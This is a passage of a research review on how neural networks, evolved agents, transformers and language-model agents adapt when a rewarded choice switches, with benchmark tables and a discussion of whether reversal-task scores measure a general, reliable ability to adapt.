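In the condition behind the first figure, a network could do very well by ignoring its rewards and changing levers at every signal. The median network made 99 errors in 300 episodes, or about one every three episodes. Without a signal, an agent that relied on outcomes would average at least one error per switch.

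The second row, which tests adaptation to unsignalled switches, corresponds to a median of 3,661 errors, or about 12 per episode. (The paper gives the total as 300,000 pulls, but 300 episodes of 100 pulls make 30,000, which also fits the 99.7 per cent.) By a rough calculation, a Bayesian filter given the odds and a 1 per cent chance of a switch on each trial would make eight or nine errors per episode, so 12 is a good result for a network with four memory units.

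In a network with only two memory units, one gate stayed nearly closed to new evidence before a switch. After an unsignalled switch, the gate opened, the memory units gradually changed, and about four trials later the network assigned a higher value to the newly better lever. When the switch was signalled, the whole change took one trial.

The researchers also compared 48 networks with 48 rats from a classic experiment in a two-armed maze. One arm always gave a reward and the other never did. The rats had 24 trials before the first reversal, 16 before the second and 8 in each later block. In both groups, errors rose sharply after each reversal and then fell, and they fell faster after later reversals. The rats showed this improvement within eight blocks, or 88 trials. To show it in the networks, the researchers had to plot the 175th, 200th and 225th episodes, each with the reversal that followed.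 If those episodes also lasted 100 pulls, the networks had completed more than 17,000 trials by then. The researchers suggest that the networks were slower because, unlike rats, they started from scratch.

### Evolving the learning rule itself

An agent can also keep changing its weights throughout its life, using a learning rule improved over earlier generations. Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, evolved such rules for an agent that moved around a grid of green and blue items. Green items were good and blue ones bad in "summer", and the reverse was true in "winter". Each agent started with random weights and lived through four seasons of 5,000 steps each.

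A rule was a short table. For each combination of an active or silent sending neuron, an active or silent receiving neuron, and a reward or punishment, it stated whether to strengthen the connection, weaken it or leave it alone. That makes eight entries with three options each, or 6,561 possible tables. Evolution also set the learning rate. The score was the number of good items minus bad items that an agent collected per season:

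| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written program that knew the task | 67 |
| Network optimised in advance, with no learning during its life | 59 |
| Best evolved rule | 50 |
| Hand-designed rule: strengthen joint activity after reward, weaken it after punishment | 0.2 |

The evolved agents' scores include all the mistakes they made while learning, both at birth and after each change of season.

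The best rule left connections unchanged after a reward. After a punishment, it weakened connections between active neurons and strengthened those from active neurons to silent ones. This made the action that had just failed less likely and the alternatives more likely. More than half of the 300 top rules from separate evolutionary runs had this form. Removing the strengthening part lowered the score to about 42.

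Yaman and colleagues suggest that rules which keep changing the weights after a reward can damage what the agent has already learned. A rule that ignores rewards also helps at a switch, because a long run of success does not keep strengthening the old choice, and the agent has no more to undo after 5,000 good steps than after 500. The ceiling on the Bayesian filter's belief has the same effect. With this rule, however, unlearning the items also disturbed behaviour that should have stayed the same. The agent bumped into walls a few times at the start of each season, although walls were bad in every season.

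The best learning rate depends on how the environment changes. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, evolved agents that had to predict the value of food from its ingredients. The ingredients had one set of values, E, in the first environment and another in the second:

E₂ = (1 − 2d) E₁

If d is 0, nothing changes at a switch. If d is 1, every good ingredient becomes equally bad and every bad one equally good. The agents started life with weights halfway between the two sets. Evolution could combine inputs, predictions and rewards in eight different terms, and it settled on

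Δw = η x (R − y)

where x is the list of ingredients, y the prediction, R the reward and η the learning rate. This is the error-correcting update that reinforcement-learning researchers write down by hand.

The evolved learning rate, η, rose with the size of the change, d, because a larger change leaves more to relearn. It fell as the researchers added noise to the rewards. When the change was small and the noise was large, η evolved to about zero, and the agents kept their starting weights throughout their lives.

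As switch probability rose from zero, η rose steeply, peaked, and then slowly fell back to zero. The initial rise reflects the trade-off between stability and speed. η fell back to zero because, when the environment is as likely to switch as to stay on every step, the last outcome doesn't help predict the next one, and learning from it only adds error. The best prediction is then the average of the two environments, which the agents had from birth.

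Agents that also had to walk to their food showed only part of this pattern. Their learning rate rose with d but fell steadily as switches became more frequent, with no initial rise. Giannakakis and colleagues point out that they had to scale down the switch probabilities for these agents, which encountered much less food in a lifetime, so the two curves are hard to compare.

A third kind of agent combines the two approaches by training a network to change its own weights as it acts. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) tested one in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* on Harlow's task, mazes and robot control, but the reward rule in those tasks stayed the same within an episode.

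### Switches unlike those in training

An evolved learning rate suits the hazard rate under which it evolved, and a trained recurrent network may likewise suit only the hazard rate it was trained on. In the earlier example with 80/20 odds, an agent should leave an option after three losses in a row if the hazard rate is 1 per cent, and after two if it is 5 per cent. A network that learned the three-loss rule and kept using it at the higher rate would still adapt, but it would make about two extra errors per switch. Training on a range of hazard rates should reduce these extra errors, because the network can then learn to estimate the rate, as the network in the 2016 experiment with jumping payoffs seems to have done.

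Recent work has tested this with transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer with fixed weights can take the whole record of its past choices and rewards as input and choose on that basis, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on a bandit with ten options whose rewards rose and fell in a cycle. They multiplied every reward by

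cos(2πbt)

where t is the round and b the frequency. Whenever the cosine changes sign, the best option becomes the worst. The transformer learned to copy the choices of an expert algorithm, from 100,000 samples at each of four frequencies. The test used two new ones:

| | Frequency b | Rounds between sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 | 100, 50, 33, 25 |
| Test | 0.018, 0.025 | 28, 20 |

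Over 200 rounds at each test frequency, the transformer did about as well as the expert algorithms and sometimes better, including versions that used MASTER, the change detector discussed earlier. One test frequency lies inside the trained range and the other is only 25 per cent above it, so this is good evidence that the transformer can interpolate but modest evidence that it can extrapolate. The changes were also smooth and regular, so the transformer could have learned to follow a cycle, which would not help it with switches at random times.

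Chen and colleagues also prove that a transformer can match the slowest possible growth of regret when rewards change. In their construction, the network uses only a recent window of its input and restarts when a test detects a change. The guarantee requires a training set whose size is of the order of T³ log T for T rounds. For 200 rounds, that is about 42 million before any constant factor, while the experiment used 400,000. The proof builds on the analysis of MASTER, in which Gerogiannis and colleagues have since reported an error, so the proof may need the same repair. The experimental result does not depend on the proof.

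Changing the reward odds is a milder test. *Learning to reinforcement learn* trained networks on pairs of arms with reward odds of 90/10, 75/25 or 60/40, and tested each network on the other odds. Networks trained on the two easier pairs did as well as or slightly better at 60/40 than networks trained on it. Networks trained on 60/40 transferred relatively poorly to the easier pairs, perhaps because 60/40 is so hard to learn that they never acquired a good strategy.

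The same set of tests also included arms whose reward probabilities were drawn independently. In training, the two probabilities had always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. Networks trained on these linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones. The old assumption would mislead them if, for example, A gave a reward 30 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. A would fail often, and a network that treated every failure as evidence for B would keep leaving the better arm. Networks trained on independent arms did worse on linked ones, because they had never learned to use the link.

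A new category could cause a more complete failure. If the reward had only moved between dogs and boats during training, a network could handle every switch with one unit, positive for dogs and negative for boats. No value of that unit would represent chairs. If chairs were then rewarded while the network's weights were frozen, it would keep switching between dogs and boats.

### A general skill or one family of switches?

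The evidence suggests that these agents have learned to adapt to only one family of switches. They found the rewarded option with new photographs, new odds and new rates of change while their weights stayed fixed, so they cannot have been repeating answers stored in training. But new photographs and new odds don't change the structure of the task. When the researchers did change the structure, by unlinking the arms, the agents performed worse.

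Run and Ding (2026) argue in their survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, that researchers often confuse the ability to do well on new tasks with the ability to adapt when a task changes halfway through. A model may have the first ability without the second, or handle repeated switches only within a narrow family of tasks. The difficulty of a switch depends largely on what the agent remembers when it happens. If the experimenter clears the agent's memory, as in the tests with new odds, it never has to deal with outdated evidence. A transformer that has seen 500 rewarded dogs and then three unrewarded ones still has all 503 outcomes in its input, and it has to give the last three more weight than the first 500.

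Run and Ding therefore recommend measuring recovery directly, as the number of steps until the agent's average reward reaches a set fraction of what an ideal policy would earn. They also want each memory test to include one case where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should reuse it. Both are needed because an agent that considers only its last few outcomes could pass the first, and one that never forgets might pass the second.

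Testing the broader claim would also require many more kinds of task. Miconi (2023), in *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks*, notes that researchers have relied on a small number of task families, and offers a program that generates new ones at random. The program can generate bandits and Harlow's task, and one of its random tasks required the agent to collect a key before a door would give a reward. Each new episode changes which states or stimuli bring a reward. To test adaptation to a switch, an experimenter would have to make that change mid-episode, without clearing the agent's memory.

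## Do language models adapt when the rewarded choice changes?

A language model receives a reward-switching task as text. For example, in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), the model plays a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y in each round to look for gold coins. The prompt lists every earlier trip and its result, and ends with the question of where to go next. The model gives a probability for each possible next word, and a program uses these probabilities to pick X or Y. The program then works out the reward, adds the trip to the list and sends the whole prompt again.

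The model's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only by using the record in its prompt. The same was true of the transformer trained on cyclic bandits, but a general language model has learned mostly from ordinary text. The model can also follow instructions, so the experimenter has to decide whether to tell it that the rewarded choice may change and how to respond if it does.

### Card sorting with words and pictures

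Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card sorting test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The models saw either pictures of the cards or written descriptions, and either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the average number of rules completed over ten runs. Thirty people averaged 4.73 rules.

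| Model | Pictures, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Pictures, step by step | Text, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Written reasoning made more difference than the type of input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed almost no rules when it had to answer directly from pictures, but poor vision can't explain this, because it described every card correctly in a separate check. It probably struggled because the record of its earlier choices shows which cards it chose but not which rule it was following. A model that writes down its current guess at the rule can test that guess against the next outcome.

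Performance also depended on how the task was worded. The original instructions stated that the rule would never combine two features. When Hao and colleagues removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

Hao and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the test by replacing the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The pattern of scores stayed much the same. This is good evidence that the models did not depend on familiar cards, but the models could still have learned a general strategy from descriptions of card sorting and applied it to planets.

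*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got more answers right than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. The models had a written record of past rounds in their prompts, while people saw each round's result as it ended. Newer models have since replaced all five.

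In four of the five models, most errors were perseverative, whereas people made more errors of other kinds. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models decide differently from people, but near-perfect play would produce the same pattern. With three possible rules, a perfect agent averages 1.5 errors per switch, exactly one of which is perseverative, so two-thirds of its errors are perseverative.

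### Failing to learn and failing to switch

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) presents a newer battery of tests that includes harder card-sorting conditions. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. The easy version had three possible rules and six blocks, and the hard version had four rules and eight blocks. A model that took g cards to complete a block scored 5/g for that block, or 0 if it never finished. The final score is the average over all blocks, so a model that made exactly one error per block would score 5/6, or 0.83.

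The researchers tested ten models three times in each condition, and 11 people both with and without a written record of their earlier choices:

| | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
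| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People, no record | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People with a record | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The best models made about one error per block, so the test can hardly distinguish between them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table, and the test would probably not distinguish between the newer models either.

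A model can score low because it fails to switch rules or because it has trouble learning the first one. In the hard text condition, GLM-4.5V and GPT-5 both needed an average of 6.7 cards to complete the first block. GPT-5 completed all eight blocks, but GLM-4.5V averaged only three because it had learned the task but then failed to switch. Once feedback had ruled out at least one rule in a block, 68 per cent of GLM-4.5V's choices followed a rule that had already been ruled out. GLM-4.6V spent an average of 63 cards on the first block, so its low score is little evidence of how well it switches.

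When shown pictures, the weaker models also often abandoned a correct rule after finding it. The researchers added automatic notes on which features each recent choice had matched and whether the choice was correct. These notes raised scores in many cases, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.052 in the hard picture condition).

The prompt also helped the models considerably by telling them that an error meant either a mistake or a changed rule, and that they should keep using the same feature until they were wrong. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out this strategy, but is weaker evidence that it would arrive at it without these instructions.

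### Staying after a loss

In the space-explorer experiment, the models received no such advice and could output only one token, so they could not reason in writing. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all now superseded, 200 times each for 100 trials per condition. In one condition, gold turned up on 75 per cent of visits to Planet X and 25 per cent of visits to Planet Y. In the other, it turned up on 25 per cent of visits to each planet.

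The models rarely left a planet after finding nothing. With the least random settings, the lose-shift rates were:

| | 75/25 odds | 25/25 odds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 9% |

The result shows a tendency to stay on Planet X after a loss. The odds never changed, so it does not show a failure to adapt to a reversal. Staying was the right choice at 75/25 and did not reduce the expected reward at 25/25. The tendency might slow a model's adaptation if the odds did change.

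The learning model that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices gives a rough idea of what would happen. It combines the simple value update with this rule for choosing the less valued planet:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(V₁ − V₂)])

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the favoured planet and the other one, and τ controls how strictly the fitted learner picks the higher value. The estimates of τ were close to 5 in almost every condition. If X is worth 0.75 and the learner has never visited Y, so Y still has its starting value of 0, the chance of choosing Y is about 2 per cent. If the odds then swapped, the value of X would fall towards 0.25, and the chance of choosing Y would rise to about 22 per cent. The learner would therefore begin to explore and eventually recover.

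Actual models might be less likely to change their choices than these estimates suggest, because the fitting method capped τ at 5 and most estimates reached that limit. Wang and colleagues suggest testing models on bandit tasks in which the reward probabilities change.

### A model trained to imitate people

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained further on human choices from 160 experiments. In the task, one option was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 trials the odds swapped, and the task continued for another 50.

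Over 32 runs, Centaur showed only a weak reversal on average. In some runs it settled on the first option and never switched. In others it chose that option 40 to 60 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained on the human choices, reversed more clearly, though both models are now old.

Centaur was nevertheless better than Llama at predicting a learner's next choice from the learner's record. The two results are compatible because people and animals mostly repeat their last choice. If a learner changes options on 5 trials out of 100, a program that always predicts a repeat is right about 95 per cent of the time, but the same program would never switch if it made its own choices. Training on human records rewards a model for predicting the next choice. Those records already show when the person switched, so the model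 doesn't have to work out from its own failures when to switch.

The prediction test is limited because its learner was a simulated value learner, not a person. Namazova and colleagues did have human data for card sorting, a task that was not part of Centaur's training. Centaur made many more perseverative errors than people and abandoned correct rules more often. The feedback after a wrong choice was the word "SWITCH", defined in the prompt as meaning to try a different category.

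### Tools that stop working without warning

Language models increasingly work as agents that call software tools, and a tool can stop working partway through a task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) made this problem into a reward-switching task. In each of 90 turns, a simulated user asked the agent to find a meeting time and draft an email. The agent had fifteen lookup tools, in three groups of five, that all did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other groups returned a bare failure message.

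The working group changed after turns 15, 40 and 65, and nothing in the instructions warned the agent. At the second and third points, Ye copied the session and continued it in three ways:

| Turns | Working group |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A |
| 16–40 | B |
| 41–65 | A (a return), C (a new group) or still B (the control) |
| 66–90 | A, B or C, continuing from the sessions that had changed at turn 40 |

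The three copies shared the same history, so any difference between them must have come from what happened next or from chance. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times with each of four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiMo V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A smaller test used Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and none of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026.

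Ye measured accuracy by the share of lookup calls, s, that went to the working group during each period after the first change. The score for a whole session multiplies these shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

A session that ends at turn 65 has only two shares to multiply. An agent that calls the working group and one other group equally in every turn has a share of 0.5 in each period. Its Φ is 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three, even though it always gets an answer. Ye therefore measured task completion separately. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working lookup tool, used the other tools it needed and took no forbidden action.

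GPT-5.5 behaved much like this agent. When the working groups ran A, B, A, its Φ was 0.27, and after a further change to B it was 0.13. The table shows the results for turns 41 to 65, with the share of calls to the working group first and the percentage of completed turns second:

| Model | Return to A | Still B (control) | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 100% | 0.52, 98% | 0.25, 87% |
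| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.53, 75% | 0.86, 94% | 0.40, 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.82, 99% | 0.40, 100% | 0.17, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74, 74% | 0.70, 80% | 0.23, 39% |

GPT-5.5's share was the same in the control as after the return to A, so the change did not cause its low score after the return. It kept calling several groups whether or not anything had changed. The test did not penalize extra calls, and a spare tool is useful when any tool might fail. A low Φ is therefore a poor measure of whether GPT-5.5 completed the task, though a real service might charge for the extra calls or run more slowly because of them.

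MiMo's high share after the return to A, by contrast, overstates how well it adapted. In the control, it made only 40 per cent of its calls to B, even though B had been working for 25 turns, so it had never fully moved away from A. When A started working again, MiMo's old habit of calling A became correct. Group C is a better test because no earlier habit could favour it, and all four models had their lowest shares there.

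Some failures at that point were obvious. In one session, on the turn when C took over, MiMo called tools in A and B eight times, never tried C, and drafted an email saying no time was available. In another, DeepSeek had stayed with A from the start. When its lookups failed, it took meeting times from a time-zone tool and wrote the email anyway. It did much the same for the next 25 turns.

A return to B counts as perseveration only if the agent had already settled on B. Ye's standard for this was that at least 80 per cent of calls in turns 36 to 40 went to B. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10. When they then failed to call C, they went back to B in 100 and 93 per cent of those turns, respectively. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only two sessions and Claude Opus 4.8 in none of six, so the test is weak evidence of how easily either could give up a settled habit.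 Claude Opus 4.8 still completed 99 per cent of turns when C was new.

Ye also checked whether the failure messages were too vague. A clearer message, saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, hardly changed the scores of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, but this check used only four or five sessions per model.

### What an instruction can show

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently, to change groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups within a turn. The table gives the average Φ over all nine continuations, and how often the agent failed to call the working group when that group was new:

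| Model | Φ without → with instruction | New group not called, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 performed almost perfectly. Even a perfect agent would waste an average of 1.5 calls at each change. With one successful call per turn, its share of successful calls over 25 turns would be 25/26.5, or 0.94. Allowing for the control periods, a perfect agent's average Φ would be about 0.87.

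The instruction supplied the strategy, so this score isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 would have found it alone. It shows that the model could notice a failure, find a working group that the instruction did not name, and stay with it. MiMo and Gemini mostly failed to do this even when told how, so not knowing the strategy wasn't their only problem. The two models that improved most also scored higher on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

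Part of the improvement may also have come from changing the model's goal. GPT-5.5 already completed most turns, and asking it not to mix groups would raise its Φ even if it became no better at detecting changes. In a related experiment with cloud-storage tools, Ye described five tool groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under the first description and about one under the second. A fairer test of the strategy would compare three instructions: one that only warns that tools may stop working, one that only asks for a single group per turn, and the full version.

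Another approach uses a task where following the instruction is not enough. In the task with four made-up words, a model that applied "repeat what worked, change what failed" to each word separately would make a mistake on every word after a switch, not just the first. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* compares the share of sessions in which people and models infer the context instead.

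Ye also suggests making tools fail at random, so that a single failure no longer proves a change. An agent that followed the instruction literally would then sometimes leave the better group after a random failure.

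## Do scores on these tasks measure a general ability to adapt?

Ye instructed language models to reuse whatever worked last and change as soon as it fails, which is a version of a simple strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. On a task with two options and deterministic rewards, no agent can do better than this strategy unless it can predict the switch. If the reward moves from dogs to boats, an agent that follows the rule picks one more dog, gets nothing, then changes to boats and stays there.

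The rule uses only the last choice and its outcome. An agent can follow it without estimating the hazard rate or representing a hidden context, so a perfect score on such a task is no evidence that the agent does either. The unseen-exemplar test doesn't rule out this strategy, because an agent that recognises boats can apply the rule to boats it has never seen.

Some changes to the task do separate the rule from better strategies:

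| Task | Win-stay, lose-shift | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, certain rewards | 1 error per switch | 1 error per switch |
| Ten options, certain rewards | 9 errors per switch, if it changes at random | 5 errors per switch |
| Two options, a switch exactly every 50 trials | 1 error per switch | None |
| Four stimuli whose correct answers all reverse together | 4 errors per switch, if it treats each separately | 1 error per switch |
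| Two options at 80/20 | Wrong on 20 per cent of trials between switches | Wrong far less often |

When rewards are uncertain, an experimenter can detect an agent that simply switches after every loss only by looking later in the block, when it abandons the better option after each unlucky trial. A count of perseverative errors would make this agent look more flexible than a less crude one that waits for two losses in a row. If the better option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, the first agent leaves the old option after an average of 1.25 errors following a reversal, while the second takes 2.8.

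*Cognitive, Affective, and Feedback-Based Flexibility* (Kraft, Rademacher and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 100 students judged digits either as odd or even or as above or below five. The correct kind of judgement changed every 6 to 15 trials, and only the feedback revealed the change. To discourage win-stay, lose-shift, the researchers gave false negative feedback in a fifth of the blocks, but never in the first four trials after a switch or the last trial before one. Because the score counted only the errors right after a switch, an agent that followed win-stay, lose-shift would still have averaged exactly one error, the best possible score, compared with the students' average of 1.72.

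### Does the same person get the same score twice?

A test of a lasting ability should give a person a similar score on different days. Psychologists often measure this with an intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from stable differences between people. By one common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

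Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, tested people twice at odds of 80/20, with five reversals in 160 trials. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, used a longer task that also included periods when both options were equally good. The table gives the ICCs for simple averages of people's choices:

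| Measure | Waltmann and colleagues (38 people, one week apart) | Schaaf and colleagues (47 people, five weeks apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better option | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Repeating a choice after a win | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Changing a choice after a loss | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Perseveration | 0.35 | – |

Personality questionnaires in the study by Schaaf and colleagues had test-retest reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* reports a reliability of only 0.28 for performance on a reversal task that 49 people took twice.

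The most stable measures describe a person's habits after a win or a loss. Perseveration, which comes closest to what people usually mean by inflexibility, was the least stable, perhaps partly because a session with five reversals offers few chances to perseverate. When Waltmann and colleagues analysed both sessions in a single statistical model, the estimated reliability of perseveration rose to 0.72. In their simulations, simple averages tended to underestimate the reliability of choice measures and the joint model tended to overestimate it, so the true value is probably between the two estimates.

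Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, found a similar pattern in 150 people. The reliability of perseveration was poor when calculated from simple averages and only fair in the joint model. They also simulated studies of different sizes and found that, for a typical choice or reaction-time measure, they needed 167 people to estimate the share of variation due to differences between people to within 0.05 with 80 per cent confidence. The figures from 38 and 47 people are therefore rough.

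Fitting a learning model does not always give a more stable measure. In the reversal task of Schaaf and colleagues, the learning rate for rewards had an ICC of at most 0.12, whichever fitting method they used. In simulations where each person's learning rate stayed the same, the ICC was between 0.53 and 0.72, so noise in the fitting explains only part of the instability. Participants may also have learned differently on the two occasions. Williams and colleagues used a model with a single learning rate for both wins and losses, and found good to excellent reliability when the fitting used data from the whole group.

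Reliability estimates for card sorting vary even more. *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice* (Kopp, Lange and Steinke, 2019) cites an earlier study that tested 142 healthy volunteers twice. The reliability coefficients were 0.56 for the number of rules completed, 0.64 for perseverative errors and 0.46 for other errors. Kopp and colleagues tested neurological patients and compared the two halves of each patient's trials. Reliability was at least 0.90 for both completed rules and perseverative errors.

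The two results do not conflict. Reliability can be written as

1 − error variance / total variance

With an error variance of 10, reliability is 0.50 if the total variance is 20, but 0.90 if people differ more and the total is 100. Patients with different brain diseases probably differ from one another more than healthy volunteers do. Splitting one session in half also misses any change between days. A card-sorting test is new to people only the first time, because afterwards they know that the rule can change.

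Low reliability matters most for ranking or diagnosing individuals, and less for comparing group averages, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large group.

### The same task, stationary and walking

Some influences on a score do not cancel out. For *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026) gave 90 students two versions of a reversal task with 70/30 odds. In the stationary version, three laptops stood within arm's reach. In the other, the laptops stood on separate tables, and students walked to one to make a choice and then back to start the next trial. Each student did 160 trials of each version, in random order.

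From the eighth trial after a reversal onwards, the students chose the better option about equally often in both versions. But those who walked first repeated their previous choice more often in the stationary version than they had while walking. Those who started with the stationary version showed no significant difference in how often they repeated. For a given rate of repeating while walking, the walk-first group repeated about 11 percentage points more often in the stationary version than the other group.

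The students' ranking was much more stable than their scores. Students who often repeated a choice in one version tended to do so in the other, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 after wins and 0.48 to 0.67 after losses. The task therefore measured a real difference between people, at least within one visit. But Huang and colleagues warn that a clinic using a fixed cut-off could classify the same person differently depending on what they had been doing beforehand.

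They attribute the shift to the students' earlier walking. Practice could also explain it, if practice and the stationary version each make people repeat their choices more, by about the same amount. The two effects would then add up for students who walked first and cancel out for those who walked second, which matches the data. Williams and colleagues did find more repetition in people's second session, 77 per cent compared with 73. On either explanation, the absolute score depends on the testing conditions as well as the person.

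### Comparisons with other tests

A stable score could still reflect a narrow skill. If reversal tasks measure a general ability to adapt, people who do well on them should also do well on other tests of flexibility.

The students tested by Kraft and colleagues also did a version of the digit task in which a dot showed when to change judgements. Their errors after unsignalled switches correlated only 0.17 with how much they slowed down at signalled switches, and 0.01 with how many extra errors they made at signalled switches. The 0.17 correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

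Unreliable scores can hide a real relationship, but the limit is easy to estimate. The highest correlation that two tests can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Within the session, reliability was 0.71 for errors after unsignalled switches and 0.93 for slowing, which gives a ceiling of

√(0.71 × 0.93) = 0.81

The observed 0.17 is far below that. The extra errors at signalled switches were a much noisier measure, with a reliability of 0.37, but the ceiling for them is still 0.51.

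By contrast, slowing in the signalled digit task correlated 0.35 and 0.49 with slowing in a task where people switched between judging the sex and the emotion of faces. The two signalled tasks had different pictures and rules, while the two digit tasks shared both, so how people learned about the switch seems to have mattered more than what they were judging. The one exception was that people who made more errors after unsignalled switches also made more extra errors when they had to switch to judging emotion (a correlation of 0.26).

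Results from birds are mixed. *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)* compared a reversal task with a detour task, in which a bird has to go around a transparent barrier instead of pecking at the food behind it. Each bird performed consistently on each task across years, but performance on one task was unrelated to performance on the other. *How far will a behaviourally flexible invasive bird go to innovate?* summarises research in which Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays that were better at reversal learning were slower to solve new problems, while the two abilities were uncorrelated in four other species.

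McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023), in *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts*, found more agreement in great-tailed grackles. The birds learned which of two coloured tubes held food, then relearned it over a series of reversals. They also learned to open puzzle boxes with four ways in, and when they mastered one way, the researchers blocked it so that they had to find another. Differences between birds explained 36 per cent of the variation in switching time across these tasks, based on 15 birds. Within the tube task alone, they explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the number of trials per reversal, based on nine birds, and the uncertainty range reached almost to zero.

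It is odd for a bird to be more consistent across different tasks than within one. McCune and colleagues suggest that several processes contribute to performance and that some are more stable than others. The units may also matter, because the comparison across tasks used times in seconds, and a bird that was slow to approach any apparatus would have looked inflexible in every task.

Training experiments instead test whether practice at reversals helps with other tasks. *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness* (2023) reports that grackles trained on serial reversals became more flexible and more innovative in a new setting. Training one ability can improve another even if birds that start out good at one are not especially good at the other.

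Brain lesions provide the clearest evidence of separate abilities. *How to Improve Cognitive Flexibility* (Akbari Gharalari, Fallahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in marmosets, damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired shifts to a new stimulus dimension but not reversals, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impaired reversals but not shifts. If both tasks depended on a single ability located in one brain area, damage that impaired one task should have impaired the other too.

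### Several abilities under one name

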